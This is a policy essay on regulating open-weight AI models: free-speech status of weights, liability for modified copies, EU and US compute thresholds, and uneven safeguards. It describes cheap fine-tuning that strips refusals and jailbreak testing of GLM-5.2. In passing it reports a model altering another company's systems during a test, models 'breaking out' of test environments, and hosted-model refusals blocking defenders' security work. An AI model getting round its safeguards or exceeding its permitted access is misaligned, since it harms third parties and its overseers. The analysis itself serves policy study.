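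Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, compares weights to object code. Weights are lists of billions of numbers that people use to operate a machine, and even an expert cannot read ideas in them. He accepts that there could be exceptions, such as publishing weights to protest AI regulation.

Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, replies that nobody can read the grooves of a compact disc either, yet the law protects the music on it. He argues that a language model represents a collection of speech that people chose and arranged, much as an editor does. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this protection also covers a company's choices of training data, alignment objectives and guardrails.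 Both disagree with Rozenshtein mainly about whether those human choices still count as expression once training has turned them into numbers.

The answer affects how closely a court would examine the law. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Intermediate scrutiny requires only a substantial connection to an important interest. On Barthold's and Paradis's reasoning, a rule that dictated what to filter from the training data would be especially vulnerable to a legal challenge, because it would control a choice they regard as editorial. A rule about what a model can do after retraining would be easier to defend as a limit on function.

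Salib and his co-authors think that rules like those in SB 1047 would survive in court even if no developer could yet meet them. They compare such rules to a ban on fires during a drought, which is lawful even though it stops protesters from burning effigies. They would expect a different result if officials set an impossible standard so that no model could ever pass. A rule's history and evidence that the regulator had considered less restrictive options could therefore matter in court.

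In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) also doubt that weights are protected speech, but advise legislators to prepare for a court that disagrees. They support restrictions on dangerous models. They expect courts to treat a licensing system as an administrative prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Such a system needs clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts, and the government must justify each refusal. They also think Congress would have to pass a new law to authorise the system.

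Mark and Scher expect courts to give weight to the government's interest in preventing biological attacks. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that the groups involved were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think a court might find the risk of losing control of an AI system too abstract by comparison.

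Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, likewise recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system, whatever the legal status of weights. The administration's reviews would not fit that advice well. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, notes that the government had not published its framework by mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. If a regulator refused to let Larch's developer publish because the safeguards were not "robust enough", but had never explained how it measured robustness, the lack of a standard would be one of the developer's best arguments in court.

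## Who is responsible for a modified model

Suppose Larch's developer publishes the weights after all. Someone spends $140 on computing to remove the safeguards and uploads the modified model to a public site, where another person downloads it and uses it in an attack. The attacker has committed a crime, but may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay for the damage. The law could also place duties on the original developer, the person who modified the model, or the platform that hosts the modified copy.

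### The original developer

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines how the law could divide responsibility between developers and modifiers. The original developer usually has the most money and expertise, and knows the model best. If the model is open-weight, only the original developer can act before the weights are public. The law could require it to test how modifications might increase the risk, and to leave a safety margin, or "buffer", for likely changes. Some companies already do this voluntarily, and regulators would have few developers to supervise.

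The developer cannot predict every modification. Williams and colleagues list other possible duties, such as vetting customers, monitoring fine-tuning and cutting off people who break the rules, but accept that many are impractical for open models. A developer responsible for everything other people did with its model might forbid modification altogether, which would harm hospitals and small companies that adapt models for good reasons. If the law covered only original developers, a regulator could not act directly against someone who modified a model dangerously. A company might also set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that the law forbade the parent to do.

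### The modifier

There is an obvious case for holding the modifier responsible, since they made the change and often know its purpose. Aviation regulators take this approach. A company that wants to alter a certified aircraft must obtain a supplemental type certificate, which requires it to test how the change affects the whole aircraft.

People who modify AI models are not as easy to find as people who modify aircraft. Williams and colleagues cite a figure of more than 900,000 models on Hugging Face, many of them apparently modified versions of others, and Gomes puts the number at over two million by 2025. Compliance costs would burden start-ups and academics most. Some modifiers would not know that they had weakened a safeguard, and those who weakened one on purpose would be the least likely to register with a regulator.

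Williams and colleagues reported in March 2025 that verifiable cases of modified models causing concrete harm were also "surprisingly scarce", possibly because it is hard to prove that the modification caused the harm. They recommend voluntary guidance for everyone and legal duties for original developers, with duties for some modifiers if those measures prove insufficient.

### The platform

Williams and colleagues leave platforms to later research, but some of the arguments for giving platforms duties are fairly clear. There are far fewer platforms than modifiers, and a platform can see what people upload. It could require uploaders to name the original model and describe their changes, and remove copies advertised as having no safeguards. European food law requires similar records, in that each business must know who supplied a product and who received it, so that officials can trace contamination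 in both directions.

However, no platform could thoroughly test two million models, and an uploader could describe a model stripped of its safeguards as a writing assistant. If one site became strict, people could use another or share the files directly. A platform liable for every upload would probably also remove models that researchers need to test safeguards.

Under the EU's AI Act, as the European Commission (2025) explains in its guidelines, a developer that uploads its model to someone else's site is the model's "provider", the company with a developer's legal duties. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, generally protects hosting services from liability for illegal content until they know about it, after which they are expected to remove it quickly. But a model without safeguards is not necessarily illegal. Platforms would have a clearer duty if the law banned particular kinds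 of model, as the British government proposed for models optimised to create child sexual abuse material.

A duty to act on specific complaints seems more workable than a duty to inspect every upload. Companies that run modified models for customers could reasonably have stricter duties than sites that only store files, because the companies can filter requests and suspend accounts.

### The European one-third rule

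The AI Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission decided that this happens only when the modification significantly changes how general the model is, what it can do or how much systemic risk it poses. The Commission treats using more than one third of the original model's training computation for the modification as an indication of such a change.

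If a modifier can't know or estimate how much computation the original training took, the guidelines use a third of a legal threshold instead. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations if the original model has systemic risk, which makes the cutoff about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For other general-purpose models, the threshold is 10²³ and the cutoff is about 3.3 × 10²². The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines* gives about 3 × 10²¹ for an earlier draft, so the final cutoff for these models is roughly ten times higher.

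A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification and the data used for it. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new one does too, and the modifier has the heavier duties in Article 55. The one-third threshold applies only to modifiers other than the original provider. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that the original provider's later fine-tuning always counts as part of the same model. When a customer fine-tunes a hosted model through the developer's service, it may be unclear which of them is the modifier. The Commission suggests looking at who controls the weights.

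An example shows how high the threshold is. Someone fine-tunes a model on 10 million tokens. The original model took 10²⁵ operations to train and has 100 billion active weights (the weights it uses for each token).

Line: 10²⁵ ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Fine-tuning: 6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁸ operations

Ratio: (3.3 × 10²⁴) ÷ (6 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 560,000

The 6 × 10¹¹ in the second line is the number of operations per token, six for each of the 100 billion weights. The modifier would have to train on about 5.6 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Even training on the 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used against their filtered models would take only about 1/18,500 of the compute needed to reach it.

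Gomes calls this a "regulatory blind spot", because the most dangerous modifications need very little computation. Williams and colleagues pointed out the same weakness in computing thresholds four months before the Commission published its guidelines. They add that people can stop fine-tuning just below such a threshold, and that it can miss large improvements in ability. They cite research by Davidson and colleagues, in which most of the techniques studied for improving a finished model raised its test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. When these techniques involved fine-tuning, that typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

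### How large the gap is

The calculation shows that removing safeguards will almost never take enough computation to reach the one-third threshold, but whoever removes them may still be responsible for the modified model. The threshold is only an indication, and the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changed the model. A regulator could argue that removing the safeguards from a very capable model significantly changes its systemic risk, however little computation it takes.

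The modifier could reasonably reply that, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original computation. Neither the FAQ nor the guidelines are binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The original provider also keeps its duties. The Commission justifies the one-third threshold partly by saying that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This implies that the provider should consider the effects of smaller modifications, and the Code of Practice already calls for companies to test their safeguards against fine-tuning.

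Lowering the threshold would do little to stop attackers. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, which under the Act means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. A person who retrains a private copy is not a provider at any threshold, and a hobbyist who uploads one for free may not be either. A lower threshold would mostly affect companies that adapt models for ordinary products. The gap is therefore narrower than one might infer from the ratio of 560,000, and mainly concerns businesses that knowingly strip the safeguards from a dangerous model and distribute it.

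Williams and colleagues sketch a rule that would cover such businesses. It would apply to anyone who intentionally or knowingly made significant changes to a regulated model's safeguards. It would also apply to anyone who modified such a model and had other reasons to believe they had created an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the original developer. These modifiers would have to register with a regulator and show that the risk was acceptable or that they had reduced it, perhaps by keeping the model in a restricted environment. They might be exempt if the developer had shown that the model was harmless even without safeguards.

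This rule targets the dangerous act more directly than a computing threshold does, but a regulator would often have to prove what the modifier knew. That is easy when someone advertises a model as "uncensored", but harder when a company fine-tunes a model for medicine and never checks whether it still refuses dangerous requests.

### Derivative models in American bills

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Anyone who fine-tuned one of these models with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. With less fine-tuning than that, the copy would have remained a derivative of the original.

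For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the Californian and European thresholds are almost the same. For one trained with 10²⁷, the European threshold is ten times higher, while the Californian one is unchanged. More importantly, SB 1047 explicitly required the original developer to take reasonable care over copies below the threshold, while the European guidelines leave this to be inferred from the developer's general duties.

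SB 1047 limited the developer's responsibility to harm that creating or releasing the model had caused or materially enabled, and it excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The bill also required companies that rent out computing power to check customers, but only those using enough of it to train a covered model, so the $140 run on Larch would not have prompted a check.

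Hashim and colleagues say the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft now before Congress, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The effect on open-weight developers depends on whether a model is still "theirs" after someone else has fine-tuned it. Developers could be liable for later versions they have never seen if the clause is read broadly, but a narrow reading covers only models they trained or run themselves.

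How the clause applies also depends on whose intentions count. If a user removes Larch's safeguards and orders it to attack a hospital, the user intends the attack but the developer does not. The clause fits more naturally when nobody intended the harm, such as when an AI agent breaks into another company's systems while carrying out an ordinary task.

The sponsors' public statements somewhat support the narrow reading. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains that companies' "own models break out of test environments" and hack others. Celeste Maloy wants companies to show that they have "done their homework" before their systems are widely used. Neither mentions models that other people have altered, so a definition in the final text would prevent much litigation.

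Another bill, the AI LEAD Act, is more explicit about those who modify models. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*, the bill would treat a company that deploys an AI system as its developer if the company substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The company could then be liable for a defective design or a failure to warn. This test avoids a computing threshold, but courts would have to decide whether training a model on a few dozen examples is a substantial modification.

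| Rule | When a modifier takes on a developer's duties | Who answers for a cheaply stripped copy |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | After a significant change, indicated by one third of the original computation | Mainly the original developer, for risks it should have assessed |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | At 3 × 10²⁵ operations and more than $10 million | The original developer, if it did not take reasonable care |
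| AI LEAD Act (bill) | After a substantial modification or intentional misuse | Probably the modifier, if it deploys the copy |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Unclear | Depends on whether the copy is still the developer's model |
| Williams and colleagues' proposal | After knowingly altering safeguards in a significant way | Both the modifier and the original developer |

### When a developer should expect a modification

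Negligence law generally requires people to guard against harm they could reasonably foresee, which can include harm done by others. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act would write a similar duty into federal law for developers and deployers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

New York's highest court has decided several cases about people who removed safety equipment from machines. In 1980 it ruled for the maker of a plastic-moulding machine after a factory cut a hole in the safety gate and a worker injured his hand. The court held that the manufacturer was not responsible when the buyer had deliberately altered a safe design, even if it could have foreseen the change. In 1986, however, the court allowed a claim over a forklift whose overhead guard was easy to remove, because the maker had designed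 the forklift to work without the guard. In a 1998 case about a meat grinder, it added that a manufacturer may have to warn users about the danger of a foreseeable alteration, even when it is not liable for the design.

Publishing a model's weights is more like selling the forklift than the moulding machine, because developers release open-weight models for other people to change, often under a licence that allows it. A warning would help a hospital that might weaken the safeguards by accident, but it would not deter someone who wanted to remove them. The comparison has limits, since other states have different rules and courts have not settled whether model weights are a product.

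What a developer should have expected also depends on what researchers knew at the time of release. They have known since 2023 that fine-tuning on a few examples can remove a model's refusals and that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken them, so no developer of a capable open-weight model could now claim to be surprised by either. A licence term that bans removing safeguards would not help the developer's case, because it shows that the developer foresaw the possibility. The developer could not have tested for a technique invented a year after release, but it could have expected attacks to improve and left a safety margin.

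A developer may be able to foresee a modification but not prevent it. Larch's developer, for example, can foresee the $140 attack but can reliably prevent it only by keeping the weights private. A court would therefore have to ask whether it was reasonable to publish the model at all, given its benefits and what people could do with it once the safeguards were removed.

Victims would still find it hard to win because they would have to show that the altered model contributed to the attack, and the evidence might exist only on the attacker's computer. Williams and colleagues mention one possible change, a legal presumption of responsibility that the developer would have to rebut. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for outsiders to sue AI developers.

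The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it takes on a manufacturer's liability. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, so the directive would probably not cover a modified model uploaded by a hobbyist. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps this left and the case for a new approach in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026).

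Developers and modifiers can also divide the cost between themselves by contract, for example by having one promise to cover the other's losses. The AI LEAD Act would bar enforcement of terms that unreasonably limit liability. Such a contract does not normally bind an injured person who never agreed to it.

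## How uneven compliance changes the protection people get

Larch's developer could meet all its legal duties and still prevent very little harm if another company publishes an equally capable model whose safeguards cost $50 to remove. People's protection depends on all the models available, and some developers do far more than others to protect theirs.

### Why some models have weaker safeguards

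Protection varies partly because laws differ. The EU requires developers of the most capable models to reduce risk, California mainly requires them to publish a plan and follow it, and China's rules on public services barely apply to a company that only publishes weights. A single government can also treat hosted and open-weight models differently. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reports that the American government's voluntary review apparently excludes open-weight models, although little about the programme is public. He gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted model that altered another company's internal systems during a security test because a contractor had set up the test wrongly. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. If MacCarthy is right, publishing the weights could exempt the new version from review,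 even though Meta would be giving up control of it.

Size thresholds exempt some developers. California's SB 53 places its main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and reports that its developer, Zhipu AI, had revenue of $105 million in 2025. Zhipu's revenue has doubled every year since 2022 and at that rate would not pass $500 million until 2028, although investors already valued the company at about $65 billion in July 2026.

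Thresholds based on computation have a similar effect on small models. Gomes points to Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, released in February 2026, which includes small models in compressed versions that people can run on their own machines. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

That is about a fourteenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The exemption makes sense as long as small models are much less capable than large ones, but it becomes harder to defend as developers build more capable models with the same amount of computation.

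Companies can also interpret the same duty differently. Under the EU's Code of Practice, for example, a lenient fine-tuning test and a demanding one can both appear to comply. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, lists the level of detail in developers' safety frameworks among the choices California faces as it implements SB 53. One company might specify a fine-tuning budget in its framework, while another might promise only to run suitable tests.

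Finally, some developers have less money for safeguards, or less interest in them. Casper and colleagues think private companies have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards for open-weight models, because the research may fail and even a good safeguard will offer only limited resistance. A lack of money could explain why a developer doesn't run a test as thorough as OpenAI's, which assumed an attacker with a seven-figure budget. But a basic fine-tuning test of a mid-sized model costs a few thousand dollars at most, which any company that can train a leading model can afford. If such a company runs no test at all, its priorities are a more likely explanation than its budget.

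### Who signed the European code

The European Commission published its first list of signatories to the Code of Practice in August 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. No Chinese developer was on the list.

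xAI accepted only one chapter of the code, but that chapter covers misuse and fine-tuning attacks, so the difference between full and partial signatories matters less here. Meta and the Chinese companies did not sign, which matters more because they had published many of the most widely used open-weight models. They must still comply with the AI Act if they supply models in the EU, but they have not promised to do so in the way the code describes.

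A signature is also weak evidence of what a company does. The list dates from a year before the Commission could enforce these duties, and a company that signed might test its models less well than one that refused.

### How many developers report tests

Casper and colleagues took the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face among those that had released general-purpose models in 2025, and read the technical report or model card for each one's most downloaded model. Six organisations mentioned choosing or filtering training data for safety, sometimes in no more than three sentences. Only OpenAI reported testing its model, gpt-oss, under harmful fine-tuning. None of the ten mentioned tamper-resistant training, a staged release or a method for tracing altered copies.

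They also checked the reports for several image and video models that people often use to make deepfakes. Only the FLUX and Wan2.x reports mentioned choosing training data for safety, and none mentioned any of the other measures.

Casper and colleagues warn that a developer listed as "no mention" may have run tests and kept the results private. The survey also stops in October 2025 and measures only whether a document discusses a safeguard, not whether the safeguard works. Zhipu AI's report on GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the five measures, and CAISI found that the company had published no safeguard results for GLM-5.2 either. This suggests that reporting did not improve everywhere after October 2025, although one company cannot represent the whole industry.

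### What governments found in Chinese models

CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 show how much a result can depend on the way a tester asks. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when CAISI used published jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten longer tasks that involved building a working attack on known software flaws and didn't state a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive questions about biology less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than the American models in the comparison.

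This does not establish that Chinese developers take less care than American ones. The American models whose safeguards CAISI tested, versions of Claude Opus and GPT-5.5, were all hosted and had their filters switched on. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without an outside filter, and did not test Zhipu AI's hosted service. The gap could therefore be due to the difference between hosted and open-weight models as much as to the developers' nationality. A fairer comparison of the developers' efforts would include an American open-weight model such as gpt-oss.

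The comparison reflects what people can obtain. If anything, it understates how easily they can misuse GLM-5.2, because CAISI did not remove the model's refusals.

When UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 a few weeks later, the model's limited skill provided some of the protection that its safeguards did not. In 41 tests on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. It completed the simulated 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best hosted models. These results were preliminary because the way Moonshot AI hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run.

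### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Zhipu AI's next model, GLM-5.3, is the best evidence that Chinese developers do not publish every model as soon as they build it. When the company announced it on 14 August 2026, it warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its controls. Meanwhile, selected security partners could use it in controlled settings. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Zhipu AI helped to write, presents this as an example of how to stage a release.

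The delay did not cover every model in the family. TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reported on 27 August that GLM-5.3-Flash was already available to download, and the full model followed a day later. The full model's licence requires a security review only from organisations that have annual revenue above $10 billion and want to offer the model to others as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese news report. That condition applies to a handful of very large companies, and criminals would ignore it.

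The release shows that a Chinese company under strong competitive pressure will sometimes delay a model for safety reasons. Outsiders cannot tell whether the two-week delay made the model safer, because they cannot compare the safeguards before and after. A month later, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic could still bypass the safeguards in most of their tests. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blogger's account of Anthropic's analysis, gives a second-hand figure of about $1,200 for the cost of removing them, which an ordinary criminal group could easily afford. Zhipu AI had acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

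### The weakest model and the average model

Someone determined to cause harm can compare the available models and choose the one that is cheapest to strip of its safeguards. Let cᵢ be the cost of stripping model i, qᵢ its capability and q the capability that the attack requires. The attacker then faces a cost of

M = the lowest cᵢ among the models with qᵢ ≥ q

Suppose there are ten equally capable open-weight models. Removing the safeguards costs $50,000 for each of nine models and $50 for the tenth. The average cost is $45,005, but an attacker can choose the tenth model and pay $50. The table shows the effects of changes that developers or regulators could make.

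| Change | Average cost | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | $45,005 | $50 |
| The nine strong models become ten times as costly to strip | $450,005 | $50 |
| The weak model's cost rises to $5,000 | $45,500 | $5,000 |
| The weak model's developer never publishes it | $50,000 | $50,000 |

Making it ten times as costly to strip the safeguards from the nine strong models would take a great deal of research and would not affect this attacker. A modest improvement to the weak model would multiply the attacker's cost by a hundred. A regulator who tracked only the average cost would wrongly reward the first change over the second.

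Most people who misuse a model do not shop around like this. A teenager who asks for help with a computer virus will probably use whatever chatbot is already on their phone, and a clinic that weakens a model's refusals by accident is not looking for a weak model. For these cases, what matters is the average protection weighted by use:

A = u₁s₁ + u₂s₂ + … + u₁₀s₁₀

where uᵢ is the share of use that goes to model i, and sᵢ is the share of casual misuse and accidents that its safeguards stop. Suppose each of the nine strong models stops 95% and the weak one stops 20%. If the weak model has a tenth of all use, then

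A = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.875

Of 1,000 harmful incidents that would happen without protection, 125 still happen. If the weak model is cheap and popular enough to account for 60% of all use, A, the share of incidents prevented, falls to 0.50 and 500 incidents happen. The determined attacker pays $50 in both cases.

When nine developers are careful and one is careless, the nine still prevent most of the casual harm, provided that many people use their models. But a high average level of compliance does not mean that the public is safe from a serious attack.

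Real attackers fall between these two types. Some have a few hundred dollars and little skill, and may not know which model is weakest. But they can learn this from others, or download a copy that someone else has already stripped of its safeguards. If one group spends $50,000 stripping a strong model and 1,000 people download the copy, the cost is $50 per person, though those who download it may pay nothing.

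Sharing of this kind could undo the benefit of nine strong safeguards, or even ten. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and that sites such as Hugging Face struggle to find and remove models that break their rules. The initial effort needed to strip a model's safeguards therefore matters most when few people are willing to make it, or when sites take down the copies quickly.

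### How protecting the leading models buys time

The ten models in the example were equally capable, but in practice the best-protected models are often also the most capable, which changes the result. Suppose the nine well-protected models can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack in January, and the poorly protected model catches up in July. Until July, removing the safeguards from a model capable of the attack costs at least $50,000. After that, the cost falls to $50. The nine developers have made the attack much more expensive for six months, though they have not prevented it permanently.

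That is close to the real gap in cyber capability, which UK AISI put at four to seven months in July 2026. How much that time helps depends on what defenders do with it. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in the spring and gave access only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. About five months after the announcement, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. Vonk reports that in one of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known flaw in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

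The number of vulnerabilities found overstates how much safer people became in those months, because many organisations are slow to install patches. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its restricted release was worthwhile. Still, defenders would have had no head start if Anthropic had published the weights in the spring.

Zhipu AI's two-week delay gave its security partners a similar but smaller advantage. Two weeks is enough to repair some urgent flaws but not to update a hospital's old equipment. Even six months may be too short for a new vaccine.

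Defenders also keep this benefit only while protected models stay ahead. Each new ability that appears first in a protected model gives them another few months. If an open-weight model takes the lead in some field, defenders get no warning beyond any delay its developer chooses before release.

### Whether national rules only move the problem

A common objection to national rules is that people will switch to models from countries without them. Gomes, who develops this argument most fully, expects restrictions without a supervised alternative to push people towards unapproved tools, foreign cloud services and developers outside Western regulation. Activity would then move from places where someone can partly audit it to places where almost nobody can.

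His evidence comes mostly from related fields. In a 2025 survey by the research company Gartner, 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders said they suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited AI tools. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted AI chips over about eight months. Both examples show that people evade restrictions, but not how many people the restrictions stopped, and neither concerns open-weight models directly.

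The objection is fully correct only if nearly everyone switches to another model and loses nothing by it. Suppose a rule takes a dangerous model away from 100 people who would have misused it. If 70 find an equally useful foreign model, the rule has still stopped 30. For the objection to hold, the foreign model also has to be good enough to replace the one they lost. In July 2026, Sivesind (2026) reported in *Alert* that GLM-5.2 performed in roughly the same range as Anthropic's restricted Mythos model at finding software flaws. But CAISI's wider tests showed a large gap in what the models could do with a flaw, with GLM-5.2 scoring 21 out of 100 for building attacks and Mythos Preview scoring 57. An attacker who switched to the Chinese model in July would have lost a good deal of capability, but one who switched in September, when GLM-5.3 was available, would have lost much less.

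Restrictions can also drive away legitimate users. Axios reports that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 to investigate its security breach after safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests. A rule that makes hosted models refuse more often could therefore lead defenders to use less protected models, and ordinary users might follow. Programmes for vetted defenders reduce this problem, but only for those who can join in time.

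Several policies could reduce displacement, although they work on different parts of the problem.

Hedlin wants the American government to promise tens of billions of dollars to developers of open-weight models that meet set standards for performance and safety, and to pay only on delivery. He would also have agencies prefer secure American open-weight models where they need to run or adapt a model themselves. If these models were good and cheap, companies around the world might choose them over less protected ones, which would raise the average level of protection. Procurement would do little about the weakest model, because attackers could still use it whatever the government bought. The government would also need a safety test to decide whom to pay.

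MacCarthy argues that a ban on a dangerous open-weight model could work better than critics expect, because most people get models from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. All of these companies are subject to American law. A ban would push the model into the same underground markets that sell stolen credit cards, where ordinary companies would not want to look for it.

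For the largest models, the computing requirement supports his argument. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights, which take up about 744 gigabytes in the compressed version that CAISI tested. An Nvidia H200, one of the chips CAISI used, holds 141 gigabytes, so the weights alone fill at least six of them. Few people own such a machine, so most would have to rent one. At the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier, six chips cost only $18 an hour, so the obstacle is whether the cloud company is willing to check its customers, not the price. Smaller models run on a laptop, so their users don't face this obstacle. A ban would therefore mainly deter casual users, along with some attackers who need a very large model and can't find a foreign supplier.

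Export controls work best while a company still controls access, as when Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for everyone after the June 2026 order. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still help with open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. American officials can't use a licence requirement to stop a Chinese company from publishing a model in China.

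Controls on chips may reach further. Gomes cites an estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters and China about 15%. Limiting China's supply could slow its developers and give defenders more time to prepare. But DeepSeek released R1, a highly capable open-weight model, in January 2025 despite such controls. A chip shortage also gives a developer no reason to improve its safeguards, and might leave it with less computing power to test them.

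An agreement between the United States and China could do the most to raise the lowest level of protection, because many of the most capable open-weight models are Chinese. MacCarthy thinks the two countries could cooperate on narrow, technical risks that threaten both, and notes that their police forces already work together against online scams and child abuse networks. He would require every model, foreign or domestic, to meet American safety rules before being sold in the United States, which would give China a reason to negotiate. Hedlin expects talks to go better if both countries publish leading open-weight models, since each would then be accepting similar limits. An American proposal that affected only Chinese companies could look like an attempt to hold them back.

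Open weights would make part of such an agreement unusually easy to check. Either government could download the other country's models and test them without asking permission, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. But this would reveal a violation only after the model was public, so the two governments would also need a way to test models before release. They would have to agree on the test and the pass mark, which researchers have not managed to do. Developers in other countries could still publish a weaker model unless the agreement also covered the chips, cloud services and hosting sites they depend on.
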